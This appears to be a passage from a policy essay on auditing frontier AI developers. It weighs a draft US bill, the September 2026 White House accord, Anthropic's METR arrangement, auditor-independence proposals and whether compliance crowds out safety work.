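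Two auditors could reach opposite verdicts under this test. Suppose both expect a model to save 50 lives through medical research. One estimates a one in 10,000 chance that the model helps cause a million deaths, an expected loss of 100 lives, and fails the developer. The other estimates a one in a million chance, an expected loss of one life, and passes the developer. Neither estimate is easy to disprove, so a developer would have a strong reason to look for an auditor like the second.

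The draft also has two gaps that Congress would need to close. First, the section that creates the center would expire after three years, and developers would have one of those years to publish their frameworks, which leaves about two years of audits under the center's supervision. Second, when companies share information about an activity with the center, the draft bars governments from using that information to regulate the activity. Unless another provision overrides this, a developer could argue that the Attorney General may not use the audit that revealed its violation.

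Another section, on the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models, could displace the Illinois mandate. If Congress replaced a permanent state audit with a federal one that lapsed after three years, developers could face less scrutiny than before.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

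1. The developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the others and receives their reports.

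The developers therefore agreed only to have their controls assessed, not to have someone decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An auditor could find that a control reliably detects attempts to build chemical weapons without examining how the chatbot treats someone in distress.

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess the controls, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai makes this criticism in a Fortune article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), and adds that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. But the accord does omit these definitions, and the article's proposals, such as disclosing business relationships before work begins, would constrain Schellman too.

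*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. This timetable lets a developer hire its auditor a month before deciding what the auditor should check, and it sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

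The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal rules on similar grounds. It argues that the blueprint reads as a list of duties but leaves out earlier steps that several of them, including outside audits, depend on.

Anthropic has published more about its arrangements than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Such access could reveal problems that no customer could find. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

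The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a stricter test, under which evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. The second condition is relevant to Accenture, a large consultancy that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator. Readers would need to know how much other work the two companies do together to judge whether Accenture meets it.

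### Proposed repairs

An audit may cover the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* sets out eight factors for effective outside assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is New York's law on hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. That is good evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show that the eight factors would solve it. The Center also says that experts hardly agree on the main risks, so auditors will struggle to choose what to test.

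The British roadmap, published under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, mainly addresses a shortage of competent auditors. The government planned to have experts prepare a code of ethics and the groundwork for certifying individual assurance professionals, and it announced an £11 million fund for new methods. Training might prevent honest mistakes, such as leaving babies out of a medical test. But a skilled auditor who depends on the client for future work has the same reason to be lenient as an unskilled one. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new payment system, which suggests that lack of skill wasn't their main problem.

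The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* addresses that dependence by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. This remedy has the best evidence behind it, because Gujarat's reform also assigned auditors and paid them from a central fund, and pollution fell.

The main difference is that the fees would be opt-in, whereas the factories in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were assigned. If joining the whole scheme were voluntary, a careful developer could join while a careless one kept choosing its own auditor. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have also exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight might be open to the same influence, for instance if an administration wanted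 to help a favoured company. Publishing the method of random assignment in advance would make such interference easier to spot.

No system for assigning auditors can make up for poor tests. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Pollution auditors could measure a chimney's emissions with existing instruments, but auditors of frontier models may first have to develop the tests they need.

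### Does compliance displace safety work?

Critics of audit requirements argue that they take people away from making products safer. Defenders reply that most firms would do less safety work without the requirements. Both claims can be true because requirements affect careful and careless firms differently.

Suppose a law applies to one developer with 40 safety staff and three with none. The first developer moves four people from safety research to preparing for audits. The other three each hire four people, who spend half their time on paperwork and half on safety work. The first developer loses four people's worth of safety work, and the others together gain six. The law increases safety work overall, but it might still increase harm if the first developer builds by far the most dangerous model.

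Nobody appears to have measured how much compliance work displaces safety work at AI companies. The critics' best evidence is indirect, such as Edelman's research on employers that created grievance procedures without doing much about discrimination. But this research doesn't show that the employers would have done more about discrimination if they hadn't spent money on the procedures.

Defenders of rules that reward certificates have somewhat better evidence. Reporting to the Foundation Model Transparency Index is voluntary, and the share of companies that agreed to do it fell by more than half in a year. Hardly any eligible British organisations hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, though some of those without one may be just as secure. But New York's experience shows that firms may also do very little under a requirement that nobody enforces.

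This evidence supports requirements with real penalties over voluntary promises, at least for frontier developers, which can afford the staff to comply. The case is weaker for a small deployer with one engineer, who may have to choose between writing a risk policy and fixing the chatbot. Lawmakers could reduce that burden by accepting test results and complaint records that the firm already keeps, and by asking for a new document only when someone will use it to make a decision.
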